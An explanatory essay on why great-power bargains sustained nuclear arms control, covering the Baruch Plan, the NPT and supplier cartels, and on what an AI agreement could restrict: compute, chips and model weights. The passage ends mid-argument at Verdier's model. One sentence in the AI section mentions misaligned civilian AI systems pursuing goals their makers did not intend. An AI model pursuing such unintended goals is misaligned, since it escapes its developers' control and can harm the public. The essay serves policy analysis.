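# Why great-power bargains sustained nuclear arms control, and whether a similar bargain can hold for advanced AI

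## What nuclear agreements limit, and what AI agreements would limit

Nuclear arms control is the set of treaties, inspections and tacit understandings that restrict which states may have nuclear weapons and how many they may keep. The United States built and used the first atomic bombs in 1945 and lost its monopoly four years later, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Over the following decades, the two rivals worked together to keep other countries from getting the bomb and accepted limits on parts of their own arsenals. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that they held 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*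 (2026).

Much of nuclear arms control rests on great-power bargains, which are written or tacit agreements in which the strongest states restrain themselves, others, or both, because each gains from it. Some people in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry hope for a similar bargain. In 2023 the founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons at the funder Longview Philanthropy, discussed the proposal that year in the magazine Asterisk. He thought such analogies could break down quickly, but still drew lessons from the nuclear case. How well the comparison holds depends first on what the nuclear agreements restrict.

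### What a nuclear weapon needs

A usable nuclear weapon requires fissile material, a design that will set off the explosion, and a means of delivery. Most of the difficulty is in obtaining the fissile material, which is enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the weapon's chain reaction.

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which takes large and expensive plants because the two forms of uranium have very similar properties. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90 per cent or more. Reactors make plutonium from part of the uranium-238 in their fuel, and a reprocessing plant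 then extracts the plutonium chemically. The chemistry is well established, but spent fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely, behind heavy shielding.

Designing a bomb is a lower barrier. Several American college students have produced plausible designs from unclassified information (Carnegie Endowment, 2001), although a reliable military weapon takes a technical team with money and special facilities. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, concluded that a competent designer could be confident, without a nuclear test, that a simple fission bomb would explode. A combat aircraft or even a civilian vehicle could deliver the bomb, though fitting a warhead to a missile is much harder.

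The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, also spent far more on producing nuclear material than on designing weapons. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at $1,188 million for Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and $390 million for Hanford, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons, cost $74 million. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) found that acquiring enough highly enriched uranium is also the hardest step for a terrorist group trying to build a crude device.

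Efforts to stop a bomb programme can therefore focus on fissile material, but the quantities needed are small. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as significant, roughly enough for one bomb. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that many commercial plants that enrich uranium for power stations could, if reconfigured, make enough for hundreds of weapons a year. A treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons therefore had to deal with nuclear electricity as well.

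### Two kinds of nuclear agreement

Distribution controls restrict who else may obtain a technology. In the nuclear case, they are meant to prevent proliferation, the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to states or groups that did not have it. The central example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

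The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets different obligations for nuclear-weapon states and all other parties. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. These five agree not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state make them (Article I), while the other parties agree not to make or acquire them (Article II).

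Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. It also forbids any party to export fissile material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to share the technology. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament, but sets no deadline or numerical limits. Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

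International inspectors closely monitor the states that have given up nuclear weapons but hardly any of the material in states that have them. At the start of 2025, the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). About 1,100 tonnes of it was in weapons or available for them. International safeguards covered roughly 8 tonnes, about half of it in non-nuclear-weapon states and the rest in France.

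Limits, by contrast, are restrictions that the leading states accept on their own weapons or AI systems. Nuclear limits come mostly from treaties between Washington and Moscow. The table lists the main agreements of both kinds. Its figures for the treaties on arsenals come from the Arms Control Association, a non-governmental organisation in Washington, including its *New START at a Glance*.

| Agreement | Signed | Parties | What it restricted | In force |
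|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1968 | 191 states | Transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons; unsafeguarded nuclear exports | Since 1970 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Silos and submarine launch tubes for long-range missiles | 1972–1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Missile-defence interceptors: 200 each, later 100 | 1972–2002 |
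| SALT II | 1979 | United States, Soviet Union | 2,250 missile launchers and bombers each | Never |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | United States, Soviet Union (later its successor states) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988–2019 |
| START I | 1991 | United States, Soviet Union (later its successor states) | 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads each | 1994–2009 |
| START II | 1993 | United States, Russia | 3,000 to 3,500 deployed warheads each | Never |
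| SORT | 2002 | United States, Russia | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each | 2003–2011 |
| New START | 2010 | United States, Russia | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers each | 2011–2026 |

These treaties mostly counted delivery systems rather than the warheads themselves. SALT I counted missile silos and submarine launch tubes. START I assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and multiplied it by the number of missiles. New START let inspectors pick a missile at short notice and count its warheads, under covers that hid the details. But it still counted a heavy bomber as a single warhead, although one can carry 16 to 20, because both sides kept their bombers' weapons in storage and an inspector would have found none on board to count. START I and New START let each side keep the warheads it took off its missiles.

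Distribution controls thus mainly restrict the material, while limits mainly restrict delivery. Article I does forbid the nuclear-weapon states to help others with designs, but no agreement in the table depends on keeping secret the physics, which did not stay secret for long.

Governments may sign arms control treaties out of self-interest as well as goodwill. The article *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability (restricting weapons that reward whoever strikes first) and advantage over a rival. Governments have often pursued several at once. In the naval treaties between the world wars, the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten allowed to each of them, which limited arms and also helped them stay ahead of Japan. A bargain has to benefit each side, but the benefits can be quite different.

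### What advanced AI needs, and how armed forces use it

Developers create an advanced AI model through a training run, in which a computer program processes enormous amounts of text, images and other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them as a file. Training requires compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips, and the large numbers of chips involved need data centres with heavy demand for electricity and cooling. It also requires algorithms, the methods that determine how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and skilled people to devise those methods and manage the run. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached at a given time. Some developers keep their weights private, while others release open-weight models, which anyone may download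 and run.

Compute is the item on this list most like fissile material. Robichaud argued in Asterisk that it was the most likely limiting factor, since training a leading model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars and outsiders could locate and observe the computer clusters. He added that it is hard to tell whether a cluster is being used for good or harm. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment considered computers as something a bomb programme might want to import and judged strict export limits on them to be of secondary importance, but an AI agreement would probably put limits on computers first.

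The likeness fails, however, once a model has been trained. Each bomb needs its own plutonium, so a state that steals a bomb design still has to obtain the material. But a state that obtains a copy of a frontier model's weights avoids the training run and most of its cost, and needs only enough chips to run the model. Controlling the expensive input to training therefore does not by itself control who has the model.

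Military use covers several jobs that have little in common except software:

- In targeting, AI systems sift images and intercepted signals and propose things to strike.
- In drones, they steer or follow a target when jamming cuts the operator's radio link.
- In cyber operations, they find flaws in software, which an attacker can exploit and a defender can repair.
- In intelligence, they translate, transcribe and summarise more material than analysts could read.
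- In command support, they draft plans and compare options for staff officers.

The same AI model may summarise both intercepted messages and a law firm's contracts. Inspectors could not count such models from the air, as they can missile silos.

Separating military from civilian use would not be enough either. Robichaud pointed out that AI safety experts worry just as much about powerful civilian systems that are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. This makes it hard to copy the NPT's central exchange, which under Article IV rewarded states with peaceful technology for giving up weapons. If civilian AI systems could be dangerous, the leading states would have to find another reward, or offer access only to systems they judged safe.

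### What an AI agreement could restrict

An agreement might restrict any of the items below. The rules are illustrations, and the last column gives the nearest nuclear counterpart.

| Item | Possible rule | Kind | Nearest nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | No run above an agreed amount of compute, or none without agreed safety tests | Limit | Proposed ban on producing fissile material for weapons |
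| A leading state's own chips | A ceiling on its chips or data centres | Limit | Launcher ceilings in SALT I and New START |
| Chips for other states | Exporters refuse sales or attach conditions | Distribution control | NPT, Article III |
| Release of weights | No publication or transfer of the most capable models' weights | Distribution control | NPT, Article I |
| Particular military uses | No AI-directed cyberattacks on nuclear command systems | Limit | INF ban on one class of missile |
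| Delegation of decisions to machines | Only a human may order a nuclear launch | Limit | None in the treaties above |

Whether a rule is a limit or a distribution control depends on whom it binds. A cap on training runs that exempted the United States and China would be a distribution control, like the NPT. If only those two accepted the cap, it would be a limit, and if every state did, it would be both. The ban on releasing weights is hard to classify because it is meant to deny the models to outsiders but also restricts companies in the leading states that want to publish them.

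Some of the nuclear counterparts are weak. A proposed ban on producing fissile material for weapons has been on the agenda of the UN Conference on Disarmament for years with little progress, the Union of Concerned Scientists notes. Limits on delegating nuclear decisions to machines have fared no better. At the 2026 conference to review the NPT, an early draft of the final document referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons. The reference was gone by the fourth revision, the United Nations reported, and the conference still ended without agreement.

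Sorting the items matters because leading states have found distribution controls easier to accept than limits. The NPT has been in force for more than half a century. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. When the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in November, they announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, doubts that one kind of agreement can last long without the other. She told reporters after the review conference that nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that others would keep their non-proliferation promises without progress on disarmament.

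The question is which conditions made the nuclear bargains hold and which of them exist for AI. The leading states may need a lead that lasts long enough to bargain from, and good reason to think that wide distribution of the technology would make them less safe. They also need a way to check on each other without revealing their secrets. If the agreement limits their own strength, they also need a reason to accept that limit.

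## How the short American monopoly shaped the first attempts at control

The United States was the only state with the atomic bomb from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. During those years it proposed international control of atomic energy but got no agreement, even though a state with a monopoly on a dangerous weapon seems well placed to bargain, because it has something valuable to give up and other states have reason to fear what happens if talks fail. The NPT, which did restrict the spread of the bomb, came in 1968, after five states had tested one.

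### How long Americans expected the monopoly to last

Even before they had a bomb, American officials disagreed about how long their lead would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, argued that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. After that, they thought, only international agreements could prevent secret research and surprise attacks. Leslie Groves, the general who led the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need another ten to twenty years to build a bomb, as Williams recounts in *The Quick and the Dead* (2005).

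Others shared Groves's confidence. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which looks to these years for lessons about technologies such as AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace that confidence to a belief that the Soviet Union lacked both precision industry and good uranium ore. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and many officials were so sure of the lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

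These estimates affected how much a deal seemed worth. Someone who expected the United States to lose its monopoly in four years had more reason to trade it soon for something lasting than someone who expected it to last twenty. But the shorter the American lead, the less the Soviet Union needed to concede to end it.

### A plan to own the uranium

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons. The next month the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States needed a proposal to bring to the commission. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that had five consultants draft one under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard,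 Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system but gave up, because a bomb programme and a power programme share most of their steps. They cited an estimate that a single nationally run enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank as well as read instruments. Inspectors would also struggle to find a factory built on a principle they had never heard of, and few scientists good enough for the job would want to spend their careers on auditing. The consultants concluded that no amount of policing would work while rival nations ran such plants themselves.

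The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, control the world's uranium and thorium and run every uranium mine, enrichment plant and plutonium-producing reactor. Nations could run research reactors and some power stations, which were considered less dangerous, under licence. This would make cheating easier to spot, because any enrichment plant outside the Authority would be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have to judge whether a government was using it lawfully. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no state would have a large head start if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

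The scheme relied on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought nobody could turn into a bomb without a large further effort, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that no such fuel is technically possible. The scheme was also vague about when the United States would give up its bombs, which was what Moscow cared about most. Barnard and colleagues accepted that the monopoly "could not be permanent" and expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. But Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset, or by any particular date. The consultants added that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still be well placed, because most of the plants would still be on its territory.

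### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American case. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the choice largely to Baruch's standing with Congress and conservatives, and say that Truman soon regretted it. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, Baruch warned that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb". He kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger part in mining and refining. He also demanded that punishment for violators be certain and that no permanent member of the UN Security Council be able to veto it.

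Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that put disarmament first.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | Nations keep them |
| First step | The Authority takes control of raw materials | A survey of raw materials | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
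| American bombs | Given up late, on a schedule to be negotiated | Given up once controls and punishments work | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | A clear warning gives other states time to act | Swift punishment, with no veto | National criminal law, and Security Council action subject to veto |

In *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, Australia's foreign minister told his government that, under the American wording, the manufacture of bombs would stop only when an adequate system of control was in "effective operation" and punishments were in place. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the time, gives the Soviet timetable presented by Gromyko, under which states would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six.

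Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe think probably had no strategic value. The only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was the threat of war, and no voting rule would make that threat easier to carry out. French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the talks on to technical questions, where agreement looked easier, but Baruch's team kept returning to the veto.

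### Why the talks failed

The commission adopted its report in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked it. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, records that the negotiators admitted stalemate in May 1948 and suspended the talks in November 1949.

The order of steps was a large part of the trouble. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have collected the information and then walked away, losing little. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, thought at the time that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's order was just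 as lopsided, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no inspectors in place to check whether anyone else was building them. Rivals can sometimes avoid such problems by making equal concessions in stages, but that was hard to arrange when only one of them had any bombs.

Inspection raised what Zaidi and Dafoe call the transparency–security trade-off, in which monitoring open enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. The Soviet Union had reason to fear this, because American planners knew so little about the country's interior that they had trouble choosing targets, and inspectors would have found the atomic plants for them. Gromyko told a private committee meeting in July 1946 that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. OSTI's *International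 Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, quotes another Soviet diplomat who told an aide of Baruch's that Moscow wanted "freedom to pursue its own policies" without outside control.

The Soviet position softened that autumn. After a scientist advising the delegation warned that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. But the proposal placed these bodies under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Both men followed the talks closely, but the historian David Holloway, who studied Stalin's cables for the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, does not take this as evidence that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

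Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Soviet spies had supplied information from Los Alamos, and Soviet scientists were also learning from the official account of the Manhattan Project, which the American government published, also in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

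Moscow had grounds to doubt the Americans too. Truman would not give up the bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build any, and Baruch came to think that the United States could get its way by insisting. "After all, we've got it and they haven't," Williams quotes him as saying. On 1 July 1946, less than three weeks after his speech, American forces exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll. The Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why the plan let the United States go on making bombs through most of the transition. By the middle of that year, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude, the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and, like the Soviets, was negotiating for propaganda.

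### Whether any version could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". They think clearer thinking in Washington would not have been enough, and that success would have required a very different world. Perhaps the Soviet Union would have had to accept a junior place, or the two sides would have needed equal nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made a symmetrical deal easier to find. They also cite the historian Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

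Other writers give more weight to American choices. Summerscales (2026) says in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report but rejected Baruch's version at once. Wu faults Washington for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying little attention to what the Soviet Union required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos and main author of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation but not all of it. He thought the United States should have approached Soviet leaders directly, at the highest level, rather than through the UN.

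The pessimists have the better evidence, though it is less solid than it looks. Gromyko gave his account very late, and he had reason to make the failure seem inevitable. Zaidi and Dafoe concede that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than about the American one. But Stalin began his programme before anyone had offered him a deal, and even the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have left him without a bomb for years while the Americans kept theirs. Washington might have lost little by making a more generous offer, but there is not much sign that Stalin would have accepted it.

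### Holding on by secrecy or by force

The United States could not trade its monopoly, so it tried to prolong it. On 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. The act created a civilian commission to run the American programme and barred the sharing of atomic information with other countries, including allies. It ruled out exchanges even on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

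Britain suffered most from this. It had started the first concerted bomb programme, then moved its experts into the Manhattan Project as a junior partner. In 1944 Roosevelt had agreed with Churchill that the collaboration would continue after victory, but the act ended most of it. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. The act probably hardened that decision rather than caused it, since Britain had already restarted its project after Hiroshima. The act also kept little from Moscow, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, had already been passing Manhattan Project information to the Soviet Union. Congress reopened the exchange with Britain in 1958.

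Some people, including the air force generals Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, wanted to use the bomb to stop the Soviet programme. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would use atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist for much of his life, also called on Washington to threaten war.

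Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack. The American public was tired of war, and the Red Army could have occupied much of Europe in response. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and too little intelligence to aim them well. Officials who expected the Soviet programme to take many years also saw no urgent need to bomb it. President Eisenhower raised the idea of preventive war in private after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test in 1953, but his administration later ruled it out.

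The monopoly gave Washington much less leverage than it appeared to. Only a threat to use the bomb might have forced Stalin to accept inspectors, and American leaders were not prepared to carry it out. Wu judges that the bomb was so powerful that it was useless for influencing which side countries took in those years, when communist governments took over much of eastern Europe.

### Access in place of secrecy

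The Soviet and British tests showed that secrecy had failed. In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share selected nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to make weapons. Summerscales describes it as a modified successor to the Baruch Plan, with disarmament reduced to a distant aim. The proposal led to the creation of the IAEA in 1957, which was to regulate and inspect rather than own. Owning uranium mines no longer made sense, because uranium had turned out to be far more common than the planners of 1946 believed. The Soviet Union had dismissed the American proposal as propaganda, but it joined the agency at the start.

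Atoms for Peace changed what each side would offer in a bargain. Baruch had offered to give up American bombs eventually if everyone submitted to control. Eisenhower instead kept the bombs and offered reactors and training in return for a promise of peaceful use. Some of what the programme spread was also useful for weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. The programme also didn't stop the states already set on a bomb. France tested in February 1960 and China in October 1964.

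### Several holders close the door

China's nuclear programme gave Washington and Moscow a common concern. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow for talks on a partial nuclear test ban, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act to prevent a Chinese bomb or accept American action to prevent it. Khrushchev played down the danger and did not take up the idea. President Johnson's advisers raised it again with the Soviet ambassador in September 1964, also without success, and China tested its first bomb the next month. In 1969, after fighting on the Soviet–Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites.

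The superpowers agreed on a rule against new nuclear states, though they never agreed to use force together against one. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the NPT. The drafts were an early product of what some scholars call collusion, meaning cooperation between rivals to keep a weapon from third parties.

Most of the obstacles of 1946 had gone by then. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it no longer had to forgo the bomb while the Americans kept theirs. Moscow could also keep its secrets, because the treaty's inspections did not cover Soviet weapons plants. Neither superpower had to disarm first. Now that both had arsenals, they could ask every other country to accept the inferiority that the United States, when it alone had the bomb, had asked its main rival to accept.

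The end of the monopoly may not be the only reason the later attempt succeeded. By then Stalin was dead, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments, and satellites let each side see much of the other's forces without sending inspectors. One failure and one success are also thin evidence for a general rule. Still, the history doesn't support the idea that a monopoly makes a bargain possible.

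The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967. China qualified, having first tested little more than two years earlier. India, which tested in 1974, could join as a nuclear-weapon state only if the parties amended the treaty, and any amendment needs the consent of every nuclear-weapon state that belongs to it. France and China took no part in the negotiations and did not join until 1992, but the cut-off date allowed both to join as nuclear-weapon states.

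## Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty held

India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea are the only states that have built their first nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and South Africa later gave its weapons up. Nearly every other country joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state and stayed one, although many had the industry to build a bomb. Researchers disagree about why. Some credit threats from the superpowers, American pressure on allies or controls on nuclear exports, while others think most governments never wanted the bomb very much. These explanations depend on different conditions, some of which no longer exist.

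### What the nuclear powers promised

A non-nuclear state that joined the treaty gave up a weapon that a hostile neighbour might still acquire. In return, the nuclear powers promised protection, civilian technology and disarmament, though they kept these promises unevenly.

The treaty contains no promise of protection. Instead, in June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain backed a UN Security Council resolution under which the Council would have to act at once if anyone threatened a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons. Each of the three could veto such action, so the resolution offered little protection against the states most able to make such a threat. Alliances mattered more. Norway ruled out a bomb of its own once it was in NATO (Verdier 2008, *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*), while neutral Sweden kept a weapons programme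 until 1972.

Civilian help was easier to deliver. Members could buy reactors and fuel under safeguards, but exporters later held back the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, which some members believed Article IV entitled them to buy. Article V also promised members cheap access to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. No nuclear power ever supplied one under the treaty. Several countries with no ambition to build weapons, including Mexico, Peru and Morocco, had ratified quickly, and Verdier thinks they would have settled for much less than the treaty offered.

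The promise to disarm was the treaty's least fulfilled. Verdier writes that Washington and Moscow never kept it and that the failure has caused trouble at every review conference. The world's stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths since its peak of about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, but none of the five recognised nuclear states has set a date for giving up its arsenal. Since the treaty has survived this failure for decades, disarmament was probably not the main reason most states joined, though it may affect how long they are willing to stay.

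### Why coercion had to be rare

Political scientists used to explain the treaty either as a grand bargain that every member joined for its own benefit, or as the work of a cartel of strong states that forced it on weak ones. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argued that neither explanation works without the other.

They argue that a superpower can coerce a handful of states but not thirty, because stopping a determined government may require it to cut off aid, impose sanctions or risk losing an ally. Widespread non-proliferation is therefore possible only if most states comply willingly, because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. These willing states need some assurance that the few holdouts will not get the bomb and leave them at a disadvantage, so they depend on the superpowers to coerce the holdouts.

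Each superpower also needed the other's cooperation. If Washington alone restrained its friends, it would carry the whole burden, and Moscow could exploit the resulting quarrels. Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the trouble that new nuclear allies had caused, with France defying Washington inside NATO and China breaking with Moscow. They document how the two governments worked together to negotiate and enforce the treaty. They also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty, and report that the data support their theory. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. Such data are good evidence about enforcement, but weaker evidence that the treaty is why states that nobody had to threaten stayed non-nuclear.

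The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts the part about unruly allies. In the reviews collected by Maddux (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, he points out that in the late 1950s Washington was still pursuing nuclear sharing with NATO rather than working with Moscow against the spread of weapons. He argues that Washington changed course because the Soviet Union became able to strike American territory, which made it dangerous to give allies any control over the use of nuclear weapons. He adds that Moscow worried about West Germany all along, more than about China. If Nuti is right, the two rivals colluded because they were roughly balanced and each could destroy the other, and unequal powers would have had less reason to cooperate.

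### Closing the market

Governments that want a bomb have to obtain fissile material. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that the number of nuclear states depends heavily on how hard exporters compete to sell the means of making that material.

When many countries sell nuclear technology, an exporter that insists on strict inspections may lose the contract to one with looser requirements. Great powers can prevent this by organising a supplier cartel, a group of exporters that agree not to undercut one another's terms. The members refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants except in special cases. They also require "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those it built itself. A buyer can still get reactors, but it can't easily turn their fuel into a weapon.

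The main cartel is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States and the Soviet Union began to organise in 1975, the year after India's first test. Verdier lists Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada as the other original members. Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and found that sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants plummeted once the group existed. The number of new nuclear states fell too:

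| Period | Great powers, as Gheorghe describes them | New nuclear states | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | about 4 years |
| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | 24 years |

The trend is less striking than it first looks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb before the commercial market opened in the 1950s. If we exclude them, four states acquired the bomb between 1953 and 1974, or one every five or six years, and the drop after 1975 is modest. Gheorghe's dates also don't fit well with collusion. She describes the superpowers as largely incapable of cooperating against proliferation before 1975, but they had already drafted the treaty together by then.

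Gheorghe's account helps to explain why the treaty grew stronger after the Cold War. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that countries which refused to join could evade pressure while there were two rival superpowers, and that the end of the rivalry "supercharged" non-proliferation. Argentina, Brazil, Algeria and South Africa all joined in the 1990s. Gheorghe expects non-proliferation to weaken as power spreads among several states again, because a cartel needs unanimity and each great power may suspect the others' motives. Gibbons (2021) found early signs of this in the regular meetings of the five recognised nuclear states, which had produced little real action in eleven years.

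### Pressure on friends and deals for the hesitant

American governments did much to make the treaty hold. The historian Francis Gavin argued in a 2015 article that stopping the spread of the bomb, to friends as well as enemies, was as constant an aim of American strategy as containing communism or opening markets. He groups the methods into legal measures such as treaties, coercive measures such as sanctions, and assurances such as alliances. He attributes this effort to self-interest, since every new nuclear state would limit what the United States could do.

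Gavin's argument is too broad. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux, notes that his list includes civilian nuclear cooperation and even placing American nuclear weapons on allied soil, and asks what would fall outside it. If both sharing weapons and withholding them count as non-proliferation policy, almost any decision can confirm the theory.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that researchers had underestimated sanctions by studying only the countries that suffered them. Most governments that depended on American trade or aid, and believed Washington would cut it off, were deterred by the threat and never started a bomb programme. Those that started one anyway had less to lose or had misjudged the risk, so imposing sanctions rarely stopped them.

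Verdier put threats and rewards into one model. He imagines two neighbouring rivals that can each build a bomb at cost *c*. If only one builds it, that state gains an advantage worth *z* and its neighbour loses *z*. If both build one, neither has an advantage and each has spent *c*. Both would be better off without bombs, but whenever *z* is larger than *c*, each has reason to build one whatever the other does. The nuclear powers can change this by offering a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threatening a penalty *d* for staying out. A state then gains from joining, and complying, if

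*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

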